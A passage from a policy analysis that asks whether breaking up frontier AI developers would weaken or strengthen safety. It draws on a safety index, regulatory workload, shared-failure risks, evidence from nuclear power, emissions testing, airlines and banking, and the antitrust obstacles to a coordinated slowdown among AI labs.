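|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Standalone | 2.66 | C+ | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | Standalone | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a larger company | 2.01 | C+ | C- | Yes |
| Meta | Part of a larger company | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | Standalone | 0.88 | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of a larger company | 0.87 | F | D- | No |
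| xAI | Part of a larger company | 0.65 | D- | F | No |
| DeepSeek | Standalone | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Standalone | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The institute didn't assign the ownership labels, and DeepSeek's is debatable because a Chinese hedge fund finances it. Under these labels, the standalone labs average 1.32 and the others 1.21, but that gap means little because the standalone labs' scores range from 0.33 to 2.66. A rich parent doesn't guarantee good practice. Meta has had large advertising profits for years and scored half as much as Anthropic, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition published after SpaceX bought it.

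The low scores of Mistral and DeepSeek are a poor guide to whether the companies created by a break-up could afford safety work, because either half of OpenAI would be many times larger than Mistral. Mistral and DeepSeek also differ from the leaders in ways other than size, including the laws they operate under and how seriously their managers take severe risks. The reviewers wrote that Mistral's leadership consistently plays down the dangers of frontier AI.

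Z.ai, a Chinese developer, was the only company to tell the institute how many technical safety staff it had, and it answered "10+". It also said that it had a duty roster, had held an emergency drill, and had tested whether it could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. If these claims are accurate, a small team can manage basic emergency response. But Z.ai has not published a safety framework, a document setting out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Its F for risk assessment also suggests that it does little to test for severe dangers.

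The leaders' failures are harder to blame on a lack of resources. None of the nine companies had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment with volunteers that measures how much a model helps people do harm. Companies that can sign contracts for tens of billions of dollars of compute can afford such a trial. Almost none of the nine had paid for a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI said that outsiders finished testing its model only after staff across the company had started using it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier safety commitments.

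The scores partly measure openness. Every company that returned the survey scored higher than every company that didn't, though Z.ai scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also raises a company's score because it is one of the indicators. The institute can't check what companies tell it. Companies also rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their models from theft, which may be one of the largest fixed costs, so the institute can't compare that spending.

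So the index gives little reason to think that splitting a leading lab would necessarily make its halves careless, or that keeping it whole would make it careful.

### More companies to inspect

The American government already supervises some frontier models one at a time. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model on national security grounds, days after its release. OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess it before its public launch in July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*). In December the White House gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Three bills in Congress would let a new regulator block dangerous models.

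Supervising one more developer might not add much routine work. Suppose five developers each release four frontier models a year and a team of examiners needs three weeks for each model. (OpenAI's longest period of outside testing before a release was between two and three weeks.) A team that works 48 weeks a year can examine 16 models, so examining all 20 would take 1.25 teams. With a sixth developer, there would be 24 models, which would take 1.5 teams.

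Peaks in the regulator's workload would be a bigger problem. If all six developers released a model in the same month, the regulator would need four or five teams at once, or some companies would have to wait. Under pressure not to delay them, it might cut its tests short. Just after a split, though, the two successors' models would be nearly identical, so examiners could reuse much of their work.

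Besides testing a company's models, officials may want to know how it uses AI agents internally, who can copy its models and whether staff feel free to report problems. After a breakup, they would have to ask these questions separately at each successor. Security is the most serious concern, since a thief only has to get past the weaker successor's defences. If a court set security conditions for handing over a copy of the model, it could use the levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which range from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. Google DeepMind already uses these levels in its safety framework.

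A regulator that supervises very few companies depends on them for its knowledge and may come to serve them. OpenAI requires outside testers to get its approval before they publish results of pre-release tests. Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say over what goes into their own safety documents. If there were only one frontier developer and it told officials that a precaution was impossible, they could not ask another frontier lab whether that was true.

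With several companies, a regulator can judge each by what the others do, which economists call yardstick competition. The institute's reviewers thought OpenAI tested for the widest range of risks and Anthropic had the most detailed safety framework, so an official could ask each company why it doesn't match the other. But comparing companies with each other can't show that the whole industry is doing badly. The reviewers therefore graded them against fixed standards, and the best grade for preparing for extreme risks from future AI systems was a D+.

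Outsiders can make some comparisons of models' safety without a company's help. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines five tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, including ones disguised with common tricks, while still answering harmless ones. A regulator could run such tests on many public models fairly cheaply. The tests don't cover theft, or what a lab does with a model before releasing it.

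More independent employers could also help supervision by making it safer for staff to speak up. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy by June 2026. Reviewers thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba fell short of their policies, and they criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A researcher who reports one lab to the government may need a job at another, and regulators need such people as informants and staff. Government safety institutes are another possible employer, and they have spread to more countries, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But each new lab, auditor and institute has to recruit from the same limited pool of experts.

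Most of these benefits come from the first few companies. A second developer gives a regulator its first comparison. Adding a sixth developer helps much less, but still increases the number of places to inspect by 20%.

### Single points of failure

Concentration also creates risks for the people and businesses that use AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described concentration among AI developers as a source of single points of failure, which are components whose breakdown stops everything that relies on them, and found little research on how to prevent such risks. A year later, Bengio and colleagues added the qualification that separately built models may share the same flaws.

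Suppose 100 hospitals use one AI supplier whose service fails on 1% of days. If the supplier splits in two and each half serves 50 hospitals, the effect depends on whether the halves fail for the same reasons.

| | Days when all 100 hospitals lose service | Days when at least 50 do |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 1% | 1% |
| Two suppliers that fail independently | 0.01% | 2% |
| Two suppliers, with half of each one's failures coming from a shared cloud company | 0.5% | 1.5% |

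Splitting the supplier cuts complete failures from nearly four days a year to one day in 27 years if the new suppliers are independent, but only to about two days a year if they share a cloud. In every case, the average hospital still loses service on 1% of days, so the split replaces some complete failures with more frequent partial ones. This is an improvement if patients can go to a hospital that still works.

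The suspension of Fable 5 shows that a model can suddenly become unavailable even without a technical failure. Vipra and Korinek warned in 2023 that a provider could make whole businesses unviable by withdrawing access. Customers with a second supplier would cope better, unless the government restricted both.

A fault can also spread while the service keeps running. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a series of failures on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, after the company made most of its engineers use its own AI coding tool. Internal documents linked the failures to AI-assisted changes, but Amazon disputed that its tools were to blame. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns of a similar risk in finance, where AI agents that respond alike could all trade in the same direction and move markets faster than people would.

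A horizontal break-up would do little about such faults until the successors' models diverged. They might never diverge completely, since both companies would probably use much of the same data and hire people who had learned the same methods. The labs' safety methods also overlap, so if one fails, it may fail at several labs at once. The institute's reviewers criticised the industry's reliance on two of these methods, interpretability and reading a model's written reasoning, arguing that detecting a problem doesn't prevent it.

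Suppliers are another shared weakness. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out that the infrastructure behind AI companies is even more concentrated than the companies themselves. It notes that a bank can check whether it could replace its own AI supplier, but not how many other banks would be looking for a replacement on the same day. A regulator could collect that information. Customers and regulators would therefore gain more from two developers with different models, data and cloud suppliers than from four that share all of them.

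### Comparing the four kinds of break-up

| Break-up | Capacity for safety work | Supervision | Protection from shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Duplicates fixed costs and divides experts | One more developer to inspect and compare | Small at first, larger if the models diverge |
| Lab spin-off | Keeps the lab's team but removes the parent's support | One more developer only if the parent builds a new lab | Little, unless the new company changes suppliers |
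| Vertical separation | Depends on which business the owner must sell | Cloud companies and labs become separate sources of information | Little, because the number of cloud companies stays the same |
| Unwinding | Almost no change | Almost no change | Almost none |

DeepMind's safety researchers could stay together in a spin-off, but the new company would lose the protection of Google's security staff and have to build its own defences while trying to raise money. It might gain clearer lines of authority. The Future of Life Institute couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives. An independent company would have its own board, and its founding documents could give the board that power. Independence alone wouldn't guarantee such a check, since OpenAI is independent and its leaders can overrule its safety advisers.

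Vertical separation could make supervision easier because a cloud company that owns no models has less reason to hide what a lab is doing on its machines. A regulator could then check the lab's account against the cloud company's records. But a lab that now runs its models in its parent's data centres would have to trust another company to protect them, and inspectors would have to visit two organisations instead of one.

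If Amazon and Google had to sell their shares in Anthropic, its safety team would stay the same size and each of its models would still be held by only one company. Anthropic would also keep its long-term contracts with both companies, so a failure in either one's data centres would disrupt it as much as before.

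## What happened to safety when other industries were split up or opened to competition?

No government has broken up a frontier AI developer, so the closest evidence comes from industries that governments restructured or opened to new competitors. Safety held up well in American nuclear power and aviation. Vehicle testing stations with more rivals tested emissions less honestly, and economists still disagree about the effect on banks. None of these changes resembled a horizontal break-up of OpenAI, so the reasons for each result matter more than the result itself.

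### Nuclear plants under new owners

Many American states deregulated their electricity markets in the late 1990s and pressed utilities to sell their power stations. Between 1999 and 2007, utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies. Regulated utilities could recover their costs from customers almost regardless of how well their reactors ran, but independent owners sold power at market prices and earned nothing from a reactor while it was off. In a preliminary 2011 draft, Davis and Wolfram calculated that a typical two-reactor plant took in about $120,000 for every extra hour it ran, nearly all of it profit.

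When regulated utilities sold some of their nuclear plants, critics feared that the new owners would skimp on safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the sold plants with changes over the same years at plants that regulated utilities kept, to exclude industry-wide improvements. Fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' radiation exposure and unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction all fell at the sold plants relative to the others, though the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Output also rose. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found a 10% improvement in operating performance, mostly because outages became shorter. Hausman thinks the two results have the same cause, since an incident can shut a plant for months and better maintenance prevents both the incident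 and the lost sales.

The improvement in nuclear safety after deregulation may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods used to study emergency shutdowns, and the estimated effect became much smaller. When they left out 2008 and 2009, it was no longer statistically significant. Hausman (2019) replied in a published comment. The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither found that it got worse. The 2011 draft by Davis and Wolfram also reported fewer emergency shutdowns. The decrease fell just short of statistical significance, but the estimate ruled out an increase of more than 5%.

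Nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown this way, because meltdowns are too rare. If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of one every year, the 48 sold reactors would have a 95% chance of going a decade without any. If the new owners doubled the risk, that chance would still be 91%. Ten years without a meltdown would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the risk had changed. Researchers have to assume that the risk of a meltdown, the most serious accident, rises and falls with the number of smaller incidents.

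The sales also concentrated ownership, with the three largest owners coming to control a third of the country's nuclear capacity. The sales therefore resemble a lab spin-off or a vertical separation more than the creation of new rivals. A reactor's owner also gained nothing by being first, because it could sell all the power it produced whatever other owners did. The nuclear results are fairly good evidence about the effects of new owners and lost subsidies, but they provide little evidence about racing.

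### Garages that test their customers' cars

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less. Drivers want their cars to pass, and a garage wants each driver's future repair business, which can be worth over $2,000 a year. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

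Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. After allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood, they found that each additional rival within 0.2 miles of a station was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. Because only 7% of cars failed, this amounts to passing roughly one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed.

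Bennett and colleagues didn't catch anyone cheating, and garages don't choose their locations at random, but several comparisons point to fraud:

- The 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not pass more cars when they had more neighbours. They had no customers to lose.
- A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's stored records before the test, and the rules made this easier for cars built before 2001. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of those cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones.
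- Stations in their first year responded about four times as strongly to each rival as established stations did.

The state carried out nearly 7,000 audits of garages in 2010 and revoked 66 licences, but that evidently wasn't enough to prevent leniency. A garage's first nearby rival had about three times the average effect on leniency, and leniency kept rising until the garage had five or six rivals. In the contest model of the AI race, each additional developer also has a smaller effect than the last.

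Broader evidence links competition to better safety. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes research in which companies under more competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. Companies that misbehaved went on to do worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only if they faced strong competition. This is compatible with the New York finding. Competition makes it easier for customers to punish misconduct they dislike by going elsewhere, but the New York drivers wanted the misconduct, and the people who breathed the exhaust weren't the garages' customers, so they had no business to take elsewhere.

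### Airlines after 1978

In 1978 Congress removed federal controls on American airlines' fares and routes but left safety regulation with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, reports that accidents per million departures at established airlines fell by 54% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, and those that began with an equipment failure fell by 71%. Equipment failures therefore caused a smaller share of accidents, when cutbacks in maintenance should have made that share grow. The overall rate stayed close to its downward trend from before 1978, so deregulation doesn't seem to have changed it much in either direction.

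New airlines had a worse record on deaths. Arnold Barnett and his co-author Higgins calculated that from 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new ones. But the figure for new airlines is based on only three fatal crashes, each on a different airline, so one fewer would have changed it substantially. Most researchers found that new airlines did no worse on total accidents, which are a steadier measure because they are more common.

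An airline's finances seem to matter more for safety than how new it is. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the profit margins of 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their accidents in the following year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate, or 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. However, the link was stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with itself in better and worse years, which counts against the explanation that good managers produce both profits and safety.

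The link between profit margins and safety was strongest for the smaller airlines in the sample, while margins had no clear effect on accidents at the largest. A profit margin 5 percentage points higher went with about 20% fewer reports of less serious incidents at the smallest airlines and 10% to 12% fewer at mid-sized ones. Rose suggests that the largest airlines differed because they could raise money more easily in bad years or because regulators watched them more closely.

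Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University later found a more complicated pattern among 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. They were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target. A company that has nearly reached its goal may be the most tempted to spend a little less on safety.

Airline passengers did little to enforce safety. After a DC-10 crashed in 1989, about a third of people booking in the next two weeks avoided the model, but bookings had almost recovered within eight weeks. An airline's shares typically fell by 1% to 2% after a fatal crash. Regulation had a larger effect. In 1978 the FAA tightened its requirements for training, maintenance and equipment at small commuter airlines, and their rate of passenger deaths then fell by more than half.

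### The dispute over banks

Governments insure bank deposits, so most depositors have no reason to check whether their bank is safe. When the insurance costs every bank the same, a bank can take larger risks and leave the insurer with much of the loss. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) asked why this system worked for decades before it began to fail in the early 1980s. He thought that protection from competition had made a banking licence valuable, so banks avoided risks that could cause them to lose future profits. Once competition reduced those profits, banks had less to lose. Among the 85 large bank holding companies he studied from 1970 to 1986, those with more market power held more capital and had a lower risk of default.

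Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the evidence mixed and described a way that competition can make banks safer. A bank with few rivals charges more for loans. Its borrowers then take on riskier projects to repay the loans, more of these borrowers default, and the bank becomes less safe. Martinez-Miera and Repullo added that lower loan rates also reduce what a bank earns from the borrowers who do repay, which leaves it with less to absorb losses. In their model, bank failures become less likely as competition first increases, then more likely as it increases further.

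Research hasn't settled whether competition makes banks more or less stable. In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, Havránek and Žigraiová collected 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little connection between the two on average. The results depended partly on how researchers defined competition and stability.

Keeley's argument applies more easily to AI than Boyd and de Nicoló's. A lab that expects large profits for many years has a reason to avoid a disaster that would end them, and a break-up that made the market much less profitable would weaken that reason. Boyd and de Nicoló's mechanism has no obvious equivalent in AI, because an expensive model doesn't push its users into riskier projects the way an expensive loan pushes borrowers.

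### Four conditions

Four conditions explain most of the differences between these industries: whether buyers can see safety and want it, whether an accident is expensive for the company that causes it, whether an independent regulator inspects, and whether companies are short of money. The table covers the first three, because financial strain varies more between companies than between industries.

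| Industry | Can buyers see safety, and do they want it? | Does the company pay for an accident? | Independent inspection | Effect of competition or new owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | They can't see it | Yes, mainly through lost output | Strong, with power to close a plant | No sign of harm |
| Emissions testing | They see the result and want leniency | Rarely | Audits, but too weak | More false passes |
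| Airlines | They want it but can hardly see it | Partly | Strong | Accidents kept falling |
| Banking | Insured depositors needn't care | Partly | Strong, but varies by country | Disputed |
| Frontier AI | They see reliability but not most severe risks | Only up to what the company is worth | Case by case | Unknown |

AI buyers can tell when a model gives wrong answers, so competition should improve accuracy. Safeguards against misuse are more like emissions tests, in that customers may prefer lax ones. A biologist whose legitimate question triggers a safety filter may switch to a model with a looser one, and the people such filters protect have no say in that choice. Thanassoulis (2022) argues that a market with many small companies need not lead to misconduct if each company responds to new competitors by finding a niche. Two near-identical halves of OpenAI would have no niches at first,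 so this condition counts against a horizontal break-up. It has little bearing on a forced sale of shares.

The emissions study may apply even better to safety auditors than to labs. If labs choose and pay the auditors that the White House wants them to hire, those auditors are in much the same position as New York garages. Bennett and colleagues cite similar research on credit ratings, which became more generous after a third large agency entered the market. More auditors competing for the same few labs could lower standards even without a breakup. A regulator could avoid the problem by assigning auditors itself, as long as labs couldn't reject the strict ones.

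AI differs most from the other industries in the cost of an accident. A nuclear owner loses money as soon as a reactor stops, and an AI lab loses sales when the government suspends one of its models, as happened to Anthropic with Fable 5. That gives a lab some reason to be careful, however many rivals it has. But a lab can also take dangerous risks with models it uses only internally, without necessarily losing sales.

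Disasters that cost more than the company is worth are a harder problem, because splitting the company can remove its financial reason to prevent them. A precaution might cost $4 billion and lower the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by half a percentage point. The public would gain $25 billion on average. A company worth $1 trillion would gain only $5 billion, because it can't lose more than its own value, but that is still more than the precaution costs. If a court split the company into equal halves, each half would gain only $2.5 billion, which is less than the $4 billion cost. Splitting makes no such difference if each half could afford to pay for the accident, or if a half-sized company could cause only half as much damage. But for the worst disasters, this is a fairly strong argument against a horizontal break-up.

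Hausman warns that limited liability also leaves nuclear plant owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, so she thinks strict regulation is always necessary. In 1987, the Price-Anderson Act required nuclear plants to maintain about $660 million of accident cover, according to *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987). Much of it came from payments that every operator would owe after an accident at any plant, so each had a reason to care about the others' safety. A similar fund for AI could offset some of the harm from splitting a developer, but only for disasters that the fund could cover.

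The third condition is also weaker in AI. Hausman expects that her result might not hold under a weaker regulator, because the owners' caution depends on officials who can close an unsafe plant. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors that waited longer for an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events, which is some evidence that early scrutiny helps. The correlation held after many controls, though reactors with long reviews may have differed in other ways. The United States has no permanent AI regulator with inspectors at every lab, so for now the reassuring results from nuclear power and aviation are a poor guide to what a break-up would do.

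The lack of agreed standards for AI makes this worse. An aviation inspector can check a maintenance log against a fixed schedule, but experts still disagree about how to test a model for dangerous abilities. In New York, competition led to cheating on the tests that were easy to manipulate but had almost no effect on those that were harder to manipulate. Unsettled standards are therefore a reason to delay a horizontal break-up, though this reason should weaken as the tests improve.

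Financial strain depends on the kind of break-up. Forcing Amazon and Google to sell their shares in Anthropic would cause little strain, spinning off DeepMind would cause much more, and splitting OpenAI would fall somewhere in between. Rose's results suggest watching the financially weaker successor most closely, and Hausman warns that the owner of a plant near closure may skip repairs. A court could reduce the danger by making the parent company pay for the new lab's safety work for a few years. Madsen's results are a reason to watch healthier labs too, especially one just short of a revenue target before it sells shares.

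AI also changes much faster than any of these industries. Closing a reactor for three months takes up less than 1% of a 40-year working life. If a developer can charge high prices for a new model for only about six months before cheaper ones catch up, a three-month delay for safety tests takes up half of that period. More rivals would probably shorten the period, so the faster pace of AI is another argument against adding competitors. On the other hand, when a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer can correct an ordinary fault for every customer at once, though it can't correct a stolen copy this way. An airline has to repair its aircraft one at a time.

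Fast change also makes harm harder to notice. In the early 1980s, American airlines reported 87 incidents and had about three accidents per million departures, so regulators got nearly 30 warnings for each accident. They could also compare one year with the next because the aircraft were mostly the same. AI companies have no agreed definition of an incident and no common measure of use from which to calculate a rate, and a lab may replace its main model several times a year. If a break-up made AI less safe, regulators might not be able to tell from the record until something serious had happened.

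## Would a break-up make a coordinated slowdown easier or harder?

If one lab slows down, its competitors carry on, but an agreement among all of them to slow down may break antitrust law. A horizontal break-up would make such an agreement somewhat harder to reach and keep, because one more company would have to take part. The number of companies would matter much less if a government set the pace of development.

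### Why one lab can't slow down alone

AI models improve so quickly that a lab can't pause for long without falling far behind. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that the length of the software tasks models can complete alone doubles about every four months. Felstead (2026) cites this figure in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* to argue for a pause. At that rate, a lab that paused for a year would face rivals whose models could handle tasks eight times as long. It would probably lose customers and staff, and the public would still face the risks from the other companies' models.

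In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every lab to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks this was because none of them could be confident that the others would follow. Anthropic argued in 2026 that a pause by one lab would change who was in front and might let the least cautious developers catch up. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way it could verify.

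### When an agreement is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. A promise by several labs not to release better models for a year looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

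Labs that agreed to slow down would struggle to avoid the rule that automatically condemns agreements to limit output. In a 1984 case about limits on televised college football, the Supreme Court said it would ordinarily apply that rule. It made an exception because sports teams have to cooperate to have a game at all, though it still found the limits illegal. That reasoning fits AI labs poorly, because they already make their products without one another's help.

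Even if a judge weighed the benefits and harms, the labs might lose. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had argued its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The ruling suggests that a judge should ask whether a pact helps competition, not whether it prevents accidents. Felstead sees some room for a different result in AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who aren't party to any sale.

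A lab's lawyers also have to consider the cost of losing an antitrust suit. Customers who win can collect three times their losses. In a hypothetical case where a pact reduced the value of 50 million subscriptions by $2 a month each for a year, the loss would be $1.2 billion and the damages $3.6 billion. State attorneys general can sue too, even if federal officials don't object to the pact. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the prospect of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing.

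This law would make a slowdown harder to coordinate after a horizontal break-up. Section 1 covers only agreements between separate companies, and in 1984 the Supreme Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary can't violate it by agreeing with each other. OpenAI can therefore decide on its own to delay its next model by a year. If a court split it in two, the same delay would require an agreement between competitors, and their customers could sue. If Google had to spin off DeepMind, any understanding between them about the pace of research would carry the same legal risk. A break-up order could reduce the problem by stating what safety information the successors may share, but a judge who had just created two competitors would be unlikely to let them agree on release dates.

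Lawyers noticed this difficulty well before the labs began talking about a slowdown. In 2021 Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined how European competition law would treat forms of cooperation between AI developers, including OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI before OpenAI did. They thought careful design of such cooperation could remove much of the tension with the law.

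A later proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett shows how much the design matters. Under their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the other developers, who stop work on similar models. They all resume work once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares several versions of the scheme and adds the option of a legal duty.

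| Version | What each lab commits to | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nothing, though the public may press it to pause | Low, because the labs have no agreement | Any lab can carry on |
| Audited | A contract with a shared auditor, who runs the tests and triggers pauses | Moderate, because one lab's failed test limits what another can release | A lab might leave the scheme |
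| Formal | A promise to the other labs to pause | High, because a court may treat it as automatically illegal | A lab might cheat in secret |
| Legal duty | Obedience to a statute | Very low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy | Congress has to pass it |

Felstead points out that binding promises, notification, inspection and penalties for cheating would make a private pause more effective, but would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an illegal agreement.

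### How the number of companies matters

Economists use a simple calculation to study whether competitors will keep an agreement that no court enforces. Suppose *n* equal companies agree to slow down and together earn a profit of 1 in each period, so each gets 1/*n*. A company that breaks the agreement takes the entire profit for one period. The others then stop cooperating, and competition reduces everyone's profit to zero.

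The discount factor, *δ*, is the value today of a dollar of profit one period from now. Keeping the pact is worth 1/*n* + *δ*/*n* + *δ*²/*n* + … = 1/(*n*(1 − *δ*)), and breaking it is worth 1, so companies keep the pact only if *δ* is at least 1 − 1/*n*.

A period here is the time the other companies need to notice a breach and respond. The last column of the table shows how long a period can be if companies discount future profits at an illustrative 20% a year.

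| Number of companies | Lowest discount factor at which the pact holds | Longest a breach can go unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 46 months |
| 4 | 0.75 | 19 months |
| 5 | 0.8 | 15 months |
| 8 | 0.875 | 9 months |

If a fifth equal company joined four others, the limit for detecting cheating would fall from 19 months to 15. Splitting one of four equal developers would shorten it further, to 9 months, because each half would start with an eighth of the profit and have as much to gain from cheating as one of eight equal companies. Nine months would still be ample for products on sale, because everyone would notice a much better model within days. But a lab could hide a more capable model for longer by keeping it for its own use, and after a split inspectors would have about half as long to find it.

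Real labs don't have equal shares of the profit. A company with a share *s* keeps the pact only if *δ* is at least 1 − *s*, so the smallest member has the most to gain from cheating. In a market with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the smallest company needs a discount factor of 0.9. If a court split the largest into two companies with 20% each, each half would need 0.8, up from 0.6 for the undivided company. The pact would be no weaker, though, because the company with 10% would still need the highest discount factor. On this reasoning, splitting a leader does less harm to a pact than splitting one of the smaller labs. Small labs may also lack the compute to take the whole market, which would make them less of a threat to the pact than the formula implies.

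Penalties make a pact stronger. If a company that breaks it expects to lose a fraction *c* of the prize, the lowest discount factor that sustains the pact falls to 1 − 1/(*n*(1 − *c*)). With *c* = 0.2, five companies need a discount factor of 0.75, the same as four companies that face no penalty. That expected loss could come from a government fine or from a 20% chance that a rushed model would cause a disaster and wipe out the profit. If the expected penalty is at least as large as the prize, the pact holds with any number of companies.

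The calculation is too optimistic if a short lead can become permanent. When AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, a company that cheats for a few months might stay ahead for good and take the whole market in every later period. In that case, even two companies couldn't rely on each other's patience, so keeping the number of labs small would not help much. A pact would need inspectors who could catch a breach before it produced a lasting lead.

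Every important company also has to join the slowdown. If each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 66% with four companies and 59% with five. Two halves of the same lab would probably think alike at first, so a split might lower the odds by less than these figures suggest.

Forcing Google to sell its stake in Anthropic would slightly weaken a slowdown pact. With four equal labs, Google would get its own 25% of the profit plus about 3% through its 13.4% stake. To stay in the pact, it would need a discount factor (the weight it puts on next period's profit relative to this period's) of at least 0.72 with the stake and 0.75 without it. Antitrust enforcers see this shared interest as a reason to object to such stakes, because it can also help rivals keep prices high.

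### What happened in 2026

In December 2024 the FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew guidelines from 2000 that had been American companies' main official guide to lawful cooperation. In March 2026 Felstead argued in Lawfare that fear of antitrust enforcement was deterring labs from working together on safety. He suggested that Congress could protect such work with an exemption like the existing one for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

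By the end of June, the two agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance on cooperation between competitors. Several commenters asked them to protect safety work by AI labs. The agencies don't seem to have issued the guidance by mid-November, when antitrust experts were still asking for it.

Congress considered a narrower measure in July, when Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill to give an antitrust exemption to labs that share information about threats, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, supported a proposed bill to protect legitimate work on AI security risks. Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust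 exemption to defense bill*). None of this had become law by mid-September. An exemption for threat information would let labs warn one another about a new way to misuse their models, but it wouldn't let them agree to delay a model.

The debate changed on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for *pacing*, or limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. He wants developers to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

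His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
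- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei accepts that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Evaluators inside every lab would make a pact easier to keep because they could reveal a breach sooner. The second step creates most of the antitrust risk. Fortune reported that Amodei asked the government to mediate or at least permit the discussions, and to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". A waiver for conversations might not cover a limit on how fast companies improve their products.

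Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposals the same day. Altman also said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Two days later he said that OpenAI could start work without waiting for an antitrust exemption or a new law. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

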